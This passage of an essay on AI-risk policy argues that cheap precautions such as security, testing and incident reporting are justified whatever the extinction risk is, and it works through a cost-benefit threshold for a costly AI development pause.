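Some precautions are worth their cost even if superintelligence never arrives. Better software security protects hospitals from human hackers as well as from AI agents, and controls on dangerous biological materials make an attack harder whether or not the attacker uses a chatbot. The ordinary benefits of such a measure cover its whole cost, so C in the formula is zero or less. If the measure also adds no danger, p no longer has to exceed a threshold, and people can agree to the measure without agreeing on p.

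Outside testing, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers impose some burdens, but they produce evidence about both present and future harms. The critics of evidence-based policy and the people they criticised both support outside testing and reporting harms. Narayanan, who thinks the extinction estimates are too unreliable to use, was one of the twenty people who recommended these measures in 2025.

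Cheap measures may remove only a little of the risk, however, and the agreement ends when someone proposes an expensive one. Suppose a long pause in AI development would cost 100, halve the risk of losing 10,000, and add no danger. The pause is worthwhile if that risk is above 100 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 2%. The tournament experts' estimate of about 3% would justify the pause, but the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would not.
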